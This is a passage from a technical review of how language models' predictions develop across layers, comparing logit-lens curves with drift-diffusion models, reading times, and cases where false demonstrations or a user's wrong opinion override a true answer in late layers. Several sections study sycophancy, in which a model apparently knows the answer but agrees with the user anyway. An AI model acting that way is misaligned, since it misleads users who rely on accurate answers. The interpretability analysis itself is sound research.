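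The researchers next asked whether the measures could predict human accuracy, response times, typing corrections and mouse movements. Their baseline used four quantities from the model's final layer, including the log-odds and the uncertainty over all tokens. Adding a measure taken across layers improved the prediction in many cases, often even when the baseline used the middle layer instead of the final one. But many combinations of model, measure and human response showed almost no relationship. Larger models predicted human responses better when people chose the capital from two cities or judged logical arguments, but worse when people classified animals.

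These results show that a layerwise curve contains information about difficulty that the final probabilities lack, but they don't establish that people and models use similar steps. A question could be hard for both because, for instance, it concerns an uncommon fact.

### Layers and reading time

Reading studies allow a more direct comparison with time because they measure how long people spend on each word. Researchers usually compare this reading time with the word's surprisal, its negative log probability given the preceding text. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 models and compared it with fast and slow measures of human processing.

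One collection of stories had data from self-paced reading, where people press a key to see each new word, and from the slower maze task, where they choose which of two words can continue the sentence. The improvement in fit from adding logit-lens surprisal fell from 23.6 in the first fifth of the layers to 7.1 in the last fifth for self-paced reading, but rose from 1.6 to 31.8 for the maze task. The tuned lens gave the same pattern.

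The pattern did not hold in another set of sentences, where self-paced reading times also fitted later layers better. Kuribayashi and colleagues take their results to mean that early layers resemble quick, shallow processing and late layers resemble slower processing. Depth would then correspond roughly to stages of reading, but that would not make each layer a sample of evidence.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, asked whether people spend longer on a word if a model settles its prediction later, even when the final surprisal is the same. They used eight English reading datasets, with 81,957 words in the main analysis, and ten models. For each word they calculated the resolution depth, which is the average position of the changes in its surprisal:

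D = Σ v(ℓ) · |s(ℓ) − s(ℓ−1)| / Σ |s(ℓ) − s(ℓ−1)|

Here s(ℓ) is the word's surprisal at layer ℓ, and v(ℓ) is the midpoint of that layer's step on a scale from 0 to 1. D is close to 0 if the surprisal changes only in the first few layers, and 0.5 if it changes equally at every layer.

Words with a higher D took slightly longer to read, and so did the words after them. Adding D as a predictor raised the natural log probability of reading times in new data by 0.00026 per word, making them about 0.03% more probable per word. This gain was roughly 2% of the gain from adding final surprisal to simpler measures such as word length and frequency.

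The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the layers, so their order mattered. But the effect varied a lot between datasets. GPT-2's improvement depended on one collection of newspaper articles, and Pythia's depended on one collection of stories. When the researchers treated the datasets as a sample from a larger population, the average gain was 0.07 and could easily have been zero.

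They also tried measures of the single point at which the model's prediction settles. One was the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stayed the same, which is similar to the time to decision in the study by Hu and others. None of these measures improved the prediction of reading times. The small effect therefore came from the overall distribution of changes across the network, with no sign that reading time tracks a sudden shift at one layer.

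### An abrupt jump at one layer

Multiple-choice questions can nevertheless produce a very sharp change. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets. With the logit lens, they ranked the four answer letters at every layer and followed the letter that the model eventually chose. They define the hard decision layer as the one where that letter's average rank improves most:

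hard decision layer = the ℓ that maximises average rank at ℓ−1 − average rank at ℓ

Rank 1 is the best, so a rank improves when its number falls. The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its definition in words describes a fall.

If the letters are in random order, the average rank is 2.5. The results for CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday knowledge, were:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Rank of final choice, before → at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
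|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Qwen's accuracy increase of 0.61 was the largest in the study, and Mistral's increase of 0.06 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, was the smallest. Accuracy before the jump was usually close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, although Mistral was well above that on two datasets. The paper describes the accuracies inconsistently, in one place as averages over all the layers on either side of the jump and in another as values from two neighbouring layers. The ranks come from neighbouring layers, and for Qwen they show an abrupt change.

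Gradual accumulation does not produce such a curve. Suppose that a simple accumulator chooses between two answers, with a constant drift, no head start and no bound, and that it is right 90% of the time after 36 layers. The probability that the true answer is ahead after n layers is then

P(n) = Φ(1.28 × √(n/36))

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a value. The true answer is ahead 58% of the time after one layer, 74% after nine and 85% after 24. Between layers 24 and 25, accuracy rises by only about half a percentage point. Four options would change the numbers but not the gradual shape.

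If each question instead reached a bound abruptly, the layer where this happened should vary with the strength of the evidence. Averaging over questions would blur the change, as averaging over trials did for the rats. Qwen's average remains sharp, so most questions must change at the same layer. That layer was the same on CommonsenseQA, where final accuracy was 86%, and on SuperGPQA, where it was 41%. Llama and Granite jumped at a different layer on SuperGPQA, but each jumped at a single layer across the other three datasets.

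A fixed stage of processing explains this better than a bound. Perhaps earlier layers work out which option is correct and layer 25 converts the result into a letter. If so, the logit lens would show no preference among the letters while the model represented the answer as "nitrogen" rather than "A". Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge the related limitation that intermediate layers may favour other ways of writing the same option.

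Their test of different labels fits this explanation. On one dataset, Qwen's accuracy with ordinary letters was 0.70 after the jump and 0.72 at the end. With Roman numerals, the jump was at the same layer, but accuracy rose from 0.57 after it to 0.77 at the end. The later layers still improved accuracy, so the jump did not fully settle the answer. Fine-tuning the models on similar questions, or offering three or five options, also barely moved the jump.

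Ranks can make a change look sharper than it is. If the four letters have nearly equal scores, a small push toward the chosen letter on every question can move its average rank from 2.5 to 1. The log-odds would show whether the change was large. A stable ranking after layer 25 also does not establish commitment, because the answer might still change if the residual stream were altered.

### Written tokens as a second clock

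When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the number of tokens written so far is a more natural measure of time than the number of layers. Sampling tokens at random adds real noise from step to step, and the model can finish early or continue for longer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when the preferred answer becomes stable during such a response. They asked Qwen3-4B, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and required a five-line reply that ended with a verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated the probability of each possible verdict if the model gave it at that point:

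δ(t) = ln P(yes | text so far) − ln P(no | text so far)

They define commitment as the first token at which the leading answer matches the eventual one, δ is at least 2 in magnitude (about 88% confidence), and the lead never reverses before the verdict appears.

In three versions of the task, the model's preference became stable an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict. The verdict appeared after 41 to 54 tokens, so the preference became stable about 24 to 34 tokens into the reply. In a fourth version, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, the verdict appeared after about 37 tokens on average and the preference became stable 31 tokens earlier, only about six tokens into the reply. With a stricter set of prompts, the preference still became stable before the verdict, but by fewer tokens.

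This preference, even when δ is stable, is for the answer the model will give, which may be false. In the comparison task, the model was right only 84% of the time, and in eight of the wrong replies it had committed to the false answer an average of 19 tokens in advance.

The definition also differs from commitment in the rat experiment. It requires knowing the rest of the reply, since nobody can tell at token 10 that the lead will never reverse. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether new evidence after that point would change the verdict. When they altered the model's internal vectors to move δ, the effects were small and the final answers did not reliably change. In their main runs, the model always chose the most probable token, which removed the sampling noise that makes written reasoning resemble accumulation.

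Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, do use a drift-diffusion equation for written reasoning. They recorded the final layer's vector after each sentence, and modelled the change from one sentence to the next as a drift plus noise:

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

The vector h is the current state, μ is the drift and B dW is the noise. Z is a hidden regime that can switch during the reply, changing both the drift and the noise. The researchers chose four regimes using about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight models.

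In a separate experiment, they inserted misinformation into the reasoning of two language models and repeatedly measured the probability that each would call the false claim true. The replies tended either to stay close to rejecting the claim or to move sharply towards accepting it. The fitted model had three regimes, for rejection, uncertainty and acceptance. Drift in the acceptance regime pulled replies strongly towards more acceptance. The fitted model predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of cases for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. It did better than simpler methods, but the paper's text and table give different figures for those methods, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

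A regime that pulls strongly towards one answer is somewhat like commitment, but the reply can leave it again, so it isn't a bound that ends the process. Carson and Reisizadeh also use only the final layer, so their model describes how a belief changes between sentences, but not what happens between layers within a single forward pass.

### What an accumulator model would add to layerwise curves

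No study described here fits a bounded accumulator to layerwise curves from runs in which the true answer led and was then overridden. Hu and others come closest, but their decision measures summarise layerwise curves without fitting a drift, a noise level or a bound. The two models of written reasoning and the equation for GPT-2's internal paths also have no bound.

Such a fit would have no response times to work with, and in human experiments those are mainly what separates a head start from a change in drift. On the other hand, psychologists need the model partly because they can't observe the total as it builds up, while a lens gives an estimate of it at every layer. A researcher can compare the neutral and misled curves directly, as in these hypothetical log-odds:

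| Prompt and effect of the opinion | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Wrong opinion, head start | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong opinion, weaker drift throughout | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Wrong opinion, drift reverses late | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

All three misled runs end at −1. The gap from the neutral curve is 5 at every layer shown when there is a head start, and it widens steadily from the beginning when the drift is changed. The true answer leads before it loses only in the last row, where the gap is zero until after layer 16.

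The comparison uses "head start" and "drift" only to describe a curve's shape, and it doesn't require noise or a decision bound. But it depends on the readout, because normalisation and lens bias can both change the gap.

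## Late override and the patterns that resemble it

When a model gives a false answer under a misleading prompt, its layerwise curve may show the true answer ahead in the middle layers. This lead could reflect a late override, but it could also come from the lens, or from luck if the model doesn't know the answer. A curve with no lead doesn't show whether the model knows the answer either. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a neutral prompt and an intervention as well as the curve.

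### Four explanations and what they predict

Late override and pre-emption can occur only if the model knows the answer. If it lacks the knowledge, it cannot answer reliably under either a neutral or a misleading prompt. In a readout artefact, the lens curve shows the true answer in the lead even though the model never favoured it. The false answer then has a separate cause, either pre-emption or a lack of knowledge.

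| Explanation | Curve under the misleading prompt | Neutral prompt | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | True answer leads in the middle layers, then loses | Normally correct | Ablating the late components that favour the false answer lets the true one win |
| Pre-emption | True answer never leads | Correct | The true answer wins only if the researcher removes the misleading information early |
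| No knowledge | No reliable lead | No better than guessing | Removing the misleading information leaves a guess |
| Readout artefact | True answer leads, but only under one labelling of the options | Depends on the real cause | Ablating the components that end the lead favours one letter, whichever answer it stands for |

A useful test for an override ablates particular components and lets the rest of the network run. Skipping every layer after the peak would not test for one, because it must give the same result as the logit lens, which already calculates what the model would output if those layers added nothing.

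An intervention can also push a model towards an answer's label rather than its content. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes adding a "sycophancy" vector to a model's residual stream. At extreme strengths, the model leaned heavily towards "Agree", even on prompts where the sycophantic reply was to disagree. At the layers where the vector seemed most effective, the score based on answers A and B mostly reflected the vector's effect on which letter the model favoured. Researchers should therefore conclude that a component had been overriding the true answer only if ablating it helps that answer both when it is labelled A and when it is labelled B.

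### An invented example

The runs below are invented. In each one, a 32-layer model ends with log-odds of −3. Nothing favours either answer before layer 17.

In the late override, the log-odds rise by 0.5 per layer over layers 17 to 22, peak at +3, and then fall by 0.6 per layer. In the runs with pre-emption and no knowledge, they fall by 3/16 (about 0.19) per layer from layer 17 onwards. The artefact has the same underlying curve as pre-emption, but the lens overstates "A" by 2 up to layer 24, after which the error shrinks steadily to zero at layer 32.

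| Run | Layer 16 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 32 | Neutral prompt, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | 0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| Pre-emption | 0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −2.3 | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| No knowledge | 0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −2.3 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Artefact, true answer is A | +2.0 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −3.0 | +4.0 |
| Artefact, true answer is B | −2.0 | −2.8 | −3.1 | −3.5 | −3.3 | −3.0 | +4.0 |

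The curves for pre-emption and no knowledge are identical, so only the neutral prompt separates them. The artefact looks like a weaker override, but the true answer's lead disappears when the researcher swaps the labels. The reversed version of Hu and colleagues' change-of-mind measure gives 3 for the override, 0 for pre-emption and no knowledge, and 2 for the artefact under its first labelling. The measure therefore detects leads without showing whether they are real.

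The layer at which the false answer takes over doesn't show whether the true answer was ever ahead. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) defines a "peak layer" as the first layer from which the probability of the suggested wrong answer stays at least 0.05 above that of the correct one. If the two answers share all the probability, the peak layer is 28 for the override and 17 for pre-emption. Both have a peak layer because any model that ends clearly on the suggested answer has one.

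The definition of an override also needs a minimum size and duration for the lead. If log-odds start at zero and move up or down by the same amount with equal probability at each of 16 layers, the true answer will be ahead at some point in about 80% of runs, even though the steps have no bias towards it. A researcher could require a lead of at least 1 for at least three consecutive layers, and should choose the rule before looking at the curves. The override above passes this test easily, but so does the artefact under its first labelling, so the label swap is still needed.

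### What a neutral prompt can establish

One correct answer to a neutral prompt is weak evidence of knowledge when there are four options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets 70% right, and one in seven of those correct answers is a guess. Guesses are probably easier to change. If a user's wrong opinion changes 40% of the known answers and 90% of the correct guesses, then the model had only guessed 27% of the answers that go from right to wrong. In some of these cases, the true answer could take the lead by luck, and a researcher could mistake the loss of that lead for an override of knowledge.

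Chen and colleagues used a stricter test in their study of sycophancy. The model had to answer the plain question correctly and then keep choosing the correct answer through six changes to the options. Three changes swapped the correct option's letter with that of each wrong option in turn, and the other three swapped the texts in the same way but left the letters in place. A model that always chose the same letter would fail. A model that guessed afresh each time, with a one-in-four chance on the question and a one-in-two chance on each change, would pass once in 256 attempts on average.

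A researcher can test whether a model knows the answer to an open-ended question by sampling several replies. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, taking each model's most probable reply and five random ones to each question. They counted the correct answer as known if all six replies contained it and unknown if none did, and left out the other questions. They then changed the prompt and counted how many known answers the models now got wrong.

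With three false question-and-answer pairs in the prompt, the models failed on 11% to 24% of the questions whose answers they had known, depending on the model and dataset. But they also failed on 4% to 12% when the prompt instead asked for factual answers and included a worked example. So some errors under a misleading prompt would probably occur after any change of wording, and a fair comparison needs several neutral prompts.

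The distinction also predicted which errors a researcher could fix. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, the models corrected between 9% and 51% of their errors on known questions, but only 1% to 3% on unknown ones. Part of this difference comes from the selection, because the model had already succeeded six times on each known question and failed six times on each unknown one. The result supports separating the two groups, but it does not show whether the true answer led at any layer before an error.

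A model that fails under a neutral prompt may still know the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the characters in a word. Probes could recover the correct count from the models' internal vectors, but later layers increasingly suppressed it, even without a misleading prompt. Such a case could be a late override even though the model fails the neutral test. A fall in the correct answer's probability alone would not show this, because the correct answer may never have been more probable than the wrong one.

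### The four patterns as accumulator models

If we treat the layers as an accumulator, the total drifts first towards the true answer and then towards the false one in an override. In pre-emption, the total either starts closer to the false answer or is diverted towards it from the beginning. If the language model doesn't know the true answer, only the misleading prompt moves the total. An artefact is a bias that the measurement adds to the total.

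The amount by which the log-odds change at layer ℓ could be the sum of two parts:

x(ℓ) − x(ℓ−1) = v(ℓ) + u(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the log-odds, v(ℓ) is what the model's knowledge contributes and u(ℓ) is what the misleading prompt contributes. The neutral run contains only v. In the invented example, suppose that a neutral run on a question the model knows rises by 0.5 per layer over layers 17 to 22 and by 0.1 per layer afterwards, which brings it to +4. Subtracting its changes from those of the misled run gives u:

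| Explanation | v, layers 17–22 | v, layers 23–32 | u, layers 17–22 | u, layers 23–32 | Result without u from layer 23 | Result without u from layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Pre-emption | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.69 | −0.29 | −0.1 | +4.0 |
| No knowledge | 0 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −1.1 | 0 |

The last two columns give the final log-odds if an intervention removed the misleading prompt's contribution from layer 17 or layer 23 onwards. Removing it from layer 23 restores the true answer only in the override. Removing it from layer 17 also restores the true answer in pre-emption, and leaves the model guessing if it has no knowledge. These predictions assume that the two parts add up. In a real network, each layer responds to what earlier layers have written, so removing the prompt's contribution could change v too.

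In this example, pre-emption diverts the drift. If it instead gave the false answer a head start, the log-odds would be −7 at layer 16 and then rise by the same amounts as in the neutral run, reaching −4 at layer 22 and −3 at layer 32. This would still be pre-emption because the true answer never leads, even though the log-odds move towards it throughout.

*Improving parameter recovery for conflict drift-diffusion models* (Hübner and Pelzer, 2020) describes the dual-stage two-phase model of human conflict tasks, in which the drift can change from positive to negative during a trial, as it does in a late override. The drift is at first the sum of one part from the target letter and another from the distracting letters. This sum can be negative when the distractors suggest the wrong response, which resembles pre-emption by a diverted drift. A second process then selects one of the letters and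 resets the drift. If it selects a distractor that suggests the wrong response, the new drift is negative, even if the initial drift was positive.

### What a fitted model could and could not estimate

For a single question, a researcher could fit straight lines to the changes per layer to estimate the two slopes and the layer where the lines meet. On the override curve, these would be +0.5, −0.6 and layer 22. With many questions, they could see how the slopes vary, whether the turn always comes at the same layer, and whether it comes earlier when the user sounds more certain. A neutral run of each question would also give an estimate of u.

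The misled curve alone gives only the sum of v and u. A change of −0.19 could come from an opinion that contributes −0.19 in a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, or from one that contributes −0.69 while the model's knowledge contributes +0.5. Lens bias adds another unknown, since a change in the bias from one layer to the next can't be distinguished from drift.

The noise and the bound are harder still to recover. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, proved that the drift and the bound follow uniquely from a person's choices and decision times, once the noise is set to 1 and provided the drift is not zero. Let p(t) be the probability of choosing the more common answer among decisions that end at time t. Then

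drift = √( average of (2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2 × average time) )

bound at time t = ln( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) / (2 × drift)

A forward pass always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and always after 32 layers. The more common answer therefore has a probability of 1, which makes ln(p / (1 − p)) infinite, so neither formula gives a usable value.

Pooling questions avoids the infinity. If a model gets 80% of them right, the formulas give a drift of 0.11 per layer and a bound of 6.1 at layer 32, but no information about the bound at earlier layers. In the drift-diffusion model, decisions end at many different times, so runs that all end at layer 32 contradict it.

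In principle, a set of curves can separate differences in drift from something that behaves like noise. If the drift varies between questions with a standard deviation of σ_v, and each layer also adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the variance of the log-odds after n layers is

variance = n² σ_v² + n σ²

With σ_v = 0.25 and σ = 1, the drift and the noise each contribute 16 to the variance after sixteen layers. After four layers, the drift contributes 1 and the noise 4. The variance's growth rate therefore shows which is larger.

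In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) applied a related test to recordings from the brains of two monkeys judging moving dots. In 5,927 trials with the weakest motion, the variance of the neural signal grew over time, and its values at different moments were correlated much as diffusion predicts. The monkeys saw many trials of equal difficulty, so much of the variation could come from noise, whereas a network's curves vary only because the prompts differ. These two sources of variation are also easy to confuse. *An Overcomplete Approach to Fitting Drift-Diffusion Decision Models to Trial-By-Trial Data* found that one fitting method, the method of moments, misattributed variation in drift to noise in simulated decisions.

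A good fit from an accumulation model would not prove that the layers accumulate evidence. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated a process that ignored all evidence until a single sample was strong enough to decide the choice, and an accumulation model still fitted the choices closely. Hübner and Pelzer add that a model can fit well with the wrong parameter values, particularly if the data are summaries such as means, because several sets of values can produce the same summary.

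Layerwise curves have an advantage over neural recordings. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports an attempt to classify single trials as gradual ramps or sudden steps, in which about half fitted each description best. A single forward pass has no recording noise, so a researcher can see directly whether the log-odds for one question change gradually or at one layer, as long as the curves are not averaged across questions.

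### Two mistakes with averages

Accuracy can fall from chance to below chance even if the model never favoured the true answer. Suppose that, under a misleading prompt with four options, the lens ranks the true answer first on 25% of questions up to layer 16 and on 5% at layer 32. On balance, the top-ranked answer has changed from true to false on one question in five. But the lens would also score 25% in the earlier layers if the model had no preference, because some letter always ranks first, even if its lead is tiny. Pre-emption on most questions would therefore produce the same fall.

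A drop in accuracy from 60% to 5% would be much better evidence of late override, provided the lens is not just biased towards the correct letter. Halawi and colleagues report that accuracy under false demonstrations progressively decreases after a critical layer. How far accuracy was above chance before the decrease matters as much as the decrease.

The other mistake is to treat an average curve as a count of the questions that changed. For accuracy, the fall gives a lower bound. If a is the share of questions with the true answer first at a middle layer, b is the share at the end, f is the share that went from true to false and g is the share that went the other way, then

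a − b = f − g, so f = (a − b) + g ≥ a − b

The share f also cannot exceed the smaller of a and 1 − b. On graduate-level questions with no misleading prompt, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 41% after its hard decision layer to 32% at the end. At least 9 of the 100 questions must have gone from right to wrong, and as many as 41 could have. The bound includes questions where the true answer led only by chance, as well as those where the model really favoured it.

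The true number can be far above the lower bound, as *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) shows for image classifiers. Kaya and colleagues added six classifiers at different depths of each network and trained them on the correct labels. In one network, the best of these was right on 59.3% of images and the final layer on 58.6%, a drop of only 0.7 percentage points. Yet for up to about half of a network's errors, at least one earlier classifier had given the right answer. This count is generous, since six classifiers have six chances to be right. Training on the correct labels may also have led the classifiers to use information that the rest of the network ignored.

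A mean log-odds curve gives no such bound. Suppose that half the questions go from +5 at layer 22 to +1 at layer 32, and the other half go from −1 to −5. The mean falls from +2 to −2, but the favoured answer does not change on any question. Now suppose that 60% of the questions go from +0.5 to −0.5 and the rest from +0.5 to +5. The mean rises from 0.5 to 1.7, although the true answer is no longer favoured on most questions.

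Keeping only the questions where the model ends on the false answer helps a little. A positive mean at layer 22 then shows that the true answer led there on at least one of these questions, but it doesn't show how many. If the true answer's margin over the false one is +6 on a fifth of them and −1 on the rest, the mean is +0.4.

The difference between two mean curves matches the definition of an override even less closely. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) subtracts the mean readout on sycophantic prompts from the mean on non-sycophantic ones, and treats a peak in the middle layers followed by a decline as a sign of late override. But if the non-sycophantic mean fell from +6 at the peak to +2 at the end, and the sycophantic mean fell from −2 to −3, the difference would fall from 8 to 5 while the sycophantic mean stayed negative. To count overrides, a researcher has to classify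 each question from its own curve before calculating the share.

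## False demonstrations in the prompt

The claim that language models lose a true answer late in the network comes from experiments by Halawi and colleagues, who put wrong labels on the worked examples in the prompt. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy with these prompts was about ten percentage points higher after layer 16 than after the final layer. The effect is real, but accuracy does not show on how many questions the true answer was ahead.

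### The experiment

Halawi and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. They used 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, topics and whether one statement follows from another, plus a toy task in which the model sorts objects into plants, sports and animals.

For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each. Under permuted labels, every class has a fixed wrong label, so all the positive reviews might be labelled "negative". Under random labels, each example's label is chosen at random. Under half-correct labels, half of the examples have the true label and half have the permuted one.

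With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct labels. Random labels do not point to any particular false answer, so about half of the damage from permuted labels could come from the lack of useful examples. But GPT-J also imitated the false labels. On tasks with more than two labels, its tendency to choose the permuted label roughly doubled as the number of examples rose to 40.

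Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and found that accuracy under correct and permuted labels was similar in the early layers, then diverged. They took the critical layer to be where the gap first reached half its final size. It was between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, around layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. After the critical layer, accuracy under permuted labels fell. They call this "overthinking" because stopping earlier would have given better answers.

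They also removed parts of the later network, starting after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table shows average accuracy over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Labels and parts removed | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted, nothing removed | 42.0% | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| Permuted, late layers removed | 44.6% | 47.7% | 46.1% |
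| Permuted, late attention heads removed | 46.1% | 47.6% | 44.4% |
| Permuted, late MLPs removed | 42.9% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Correct, nothing removed | 54.2% | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct, late layers removed | 53.7% | 64.0% | 62.2% |

Removing all the late layers is equivalent to applying the logit lens, but removing only their attention heads is a separate test. In GPT-J, removing these heads raised accuracy almost as much as removing the whole layers, while removing only the MLPs had little effect. The drop in accuracy across GPT-J's late layers therefore depends mainly on attention.

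### How many answers changed

Six of the datasets have two labels, five have three, and the others have four, six and fourteen, so guessing would be right 36.8% of the time on average. With permuted labels, the full GPT-J model scored 0.6 percentage points above chance. It scored 10.9 points above chance without the late layers and 10.8 without the late attention heads. With correct labels, the full model scored 28.7 points above chance, and the model without the late layers scored 27.2.

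The fall from 47.7% to 37.4% means that at least 10 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong after layer 16. The number could be as high as 48 if other answers went from wrong to right. The minimum is about 3 in 100 for GPT2-XL and 1 in 100 for GPT-NeoX.

In GPT-J, most of the gap between correct and permuted labels had opened by layer 16, where it was 16.3 points, compared with 28.1 at the end. If the layer-16 readout was informed on some questions and at chance on the rest, the informed share would be about 17% under permuted labels and 43% under correct ones. So when the examples were false, the true answer may never have ranked first on many questions that GPT-J could answer with good examples. However, this comparison exaggerates the harm from false labels, because correct examples also teach the model the task.

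Stopping early helped in all 11 models, but more consistently in some than in others. With a layer chosen for each model, it beat the full network on all 16 tasks in Llama 2 7B and on 15 in GPT-J, counting the toy task and a variant of one dataset with different labels. In several other models, including Pythia-12B, it did so on only 11 tasks. If each task were a coin flip, stopping early would win on at least 11 of the 16 about one time in ten, even without choosing a layer for each model.

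### What the accuracy measure leaves out

These accuracies are calibrated. For a task with two labels, an answer counts as correct if the probability of the true label is above that label's median across the dataset. This removes any constant preference for one label, whether from the model or the lens, but it does not show which label was more probable.

Suppose that the probability of "positive" is 0.1 and 0.2 for two negative reviews and 0.3 and 0.4 for two positive ones, and that "negative" has the rest. The median for "positive" is 0.25, so the calibrated accuracy is 100%. Yet "negative" is more probable for all four reviews, and the log-odds of the true answer for the two positive ones are −0.85 and −0.41. A fall in calibrated accuracy therefore shows that the probabilities became worse at separating the classes, but not that a true answer had been more probable before the fall.

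Halawi and colleagues also report uncalibrated results for GPT-J, which fit the definition of late override more closely. Accuracy was noisier in the early layers and sometimes no better than guessing, but stopping early was still more accurate than running the full model on most datasets. This suggests that the model favoured some true answers before later layers overrode them, though readout bias can affect these results.

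### False induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Halawi and colleagues looked for similar heads that match items by class instead of by exact token, which they call false induction heads. If the examples label apples and cherries as tools, such a head would attend to those labels when the model processes "pear" and make "tool" more likely.

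To find these heads, they calculated a score from the attention that each head pays to the labels in the examples:

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of the same class and 0.2 on the others scores 0.5. A head that attends equally to all the labels scores zero if the classes are equally common. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

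Halawi and colleagues then set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero. They had selected these heads, about 1% of the total, using only the toy task. On the 14 datasets, the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy under correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. The gap shrank by 31% when the labels were random instead of permuted, and by 15% when half were correct. Removing five random heads had little effect.

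The average is sensitive to individual datasets because it gives each percentage the same weight, however small the original gap. On RTE, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the reduction was 95%. The average over the other 13 datasets is about 35%, still a substantial effect for five heads.

The five heads also favoured the false label when Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the false label's logit rose by 6.5 more than the true label's, while the difference for random heads was close to zero. The comparison with random heads is informative, but 6.5 is not the amount that a head adds to the final log-odds, because the calculation normalises each head's output separately, which can greatly enlarge a small vector.

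### Why zeroing a head can mislead

A head's usual output may be far from zero. Suppose a head adds 2 to the log-odds of "tool" over "fruit" regardless of the examples, and another 0.5 when the examples are false. Zeroing its output removes all 2.5, whereas replacing the output with its usual value removes only the 0.5 that the false examples caused. Zeroing can also give the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that zeroing the attention weights of induction heads easily breaks Llama-3.1-8B.

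*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that zeroing and patching attention heads gave different results. Pythia-1B received eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Patching, which copied in the outputs of four heads from a run with balanced labels, restored 88% of the lost probability of "dog". Zeroing the heads that pushed most strongly towards "cat" left the probability of "dog" near zero and also lowered accuracy under balanced labels.

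Halawi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using average outputs instead. General damage to the network tends to lower accuracy, so in their experiment it would probably have hidden part of the heads' effect rather than created it. The calibrated measure also ignores a constant push towards one label. The five heads therefore probably contribute to the errors, but their share is uncertain.

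### A false answer or a new labelling

Another explanation is that the model reads the examples as redefining the labels, in which case it has not lost a truth it knew.

To test whether the model treated the labels as arbitrary symbols, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. If it did, the accuracy curves should have stayed the same. Under false examples, however, accuracy in the middle layers rose above chance with the original labels but not with A and B, so the ordinary meanings of the labels matter.

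Accuracy still fell in the later layers when the labels were A and B, although the model had no prior information about which letter the experimenters counted as correct. It fell because the model learned the mapping in the examples, which the experimenters scored as wrong. A late fall can therefore occur when there is no true answer to override, and only the earlier rise above chance depends on what the labels mean.

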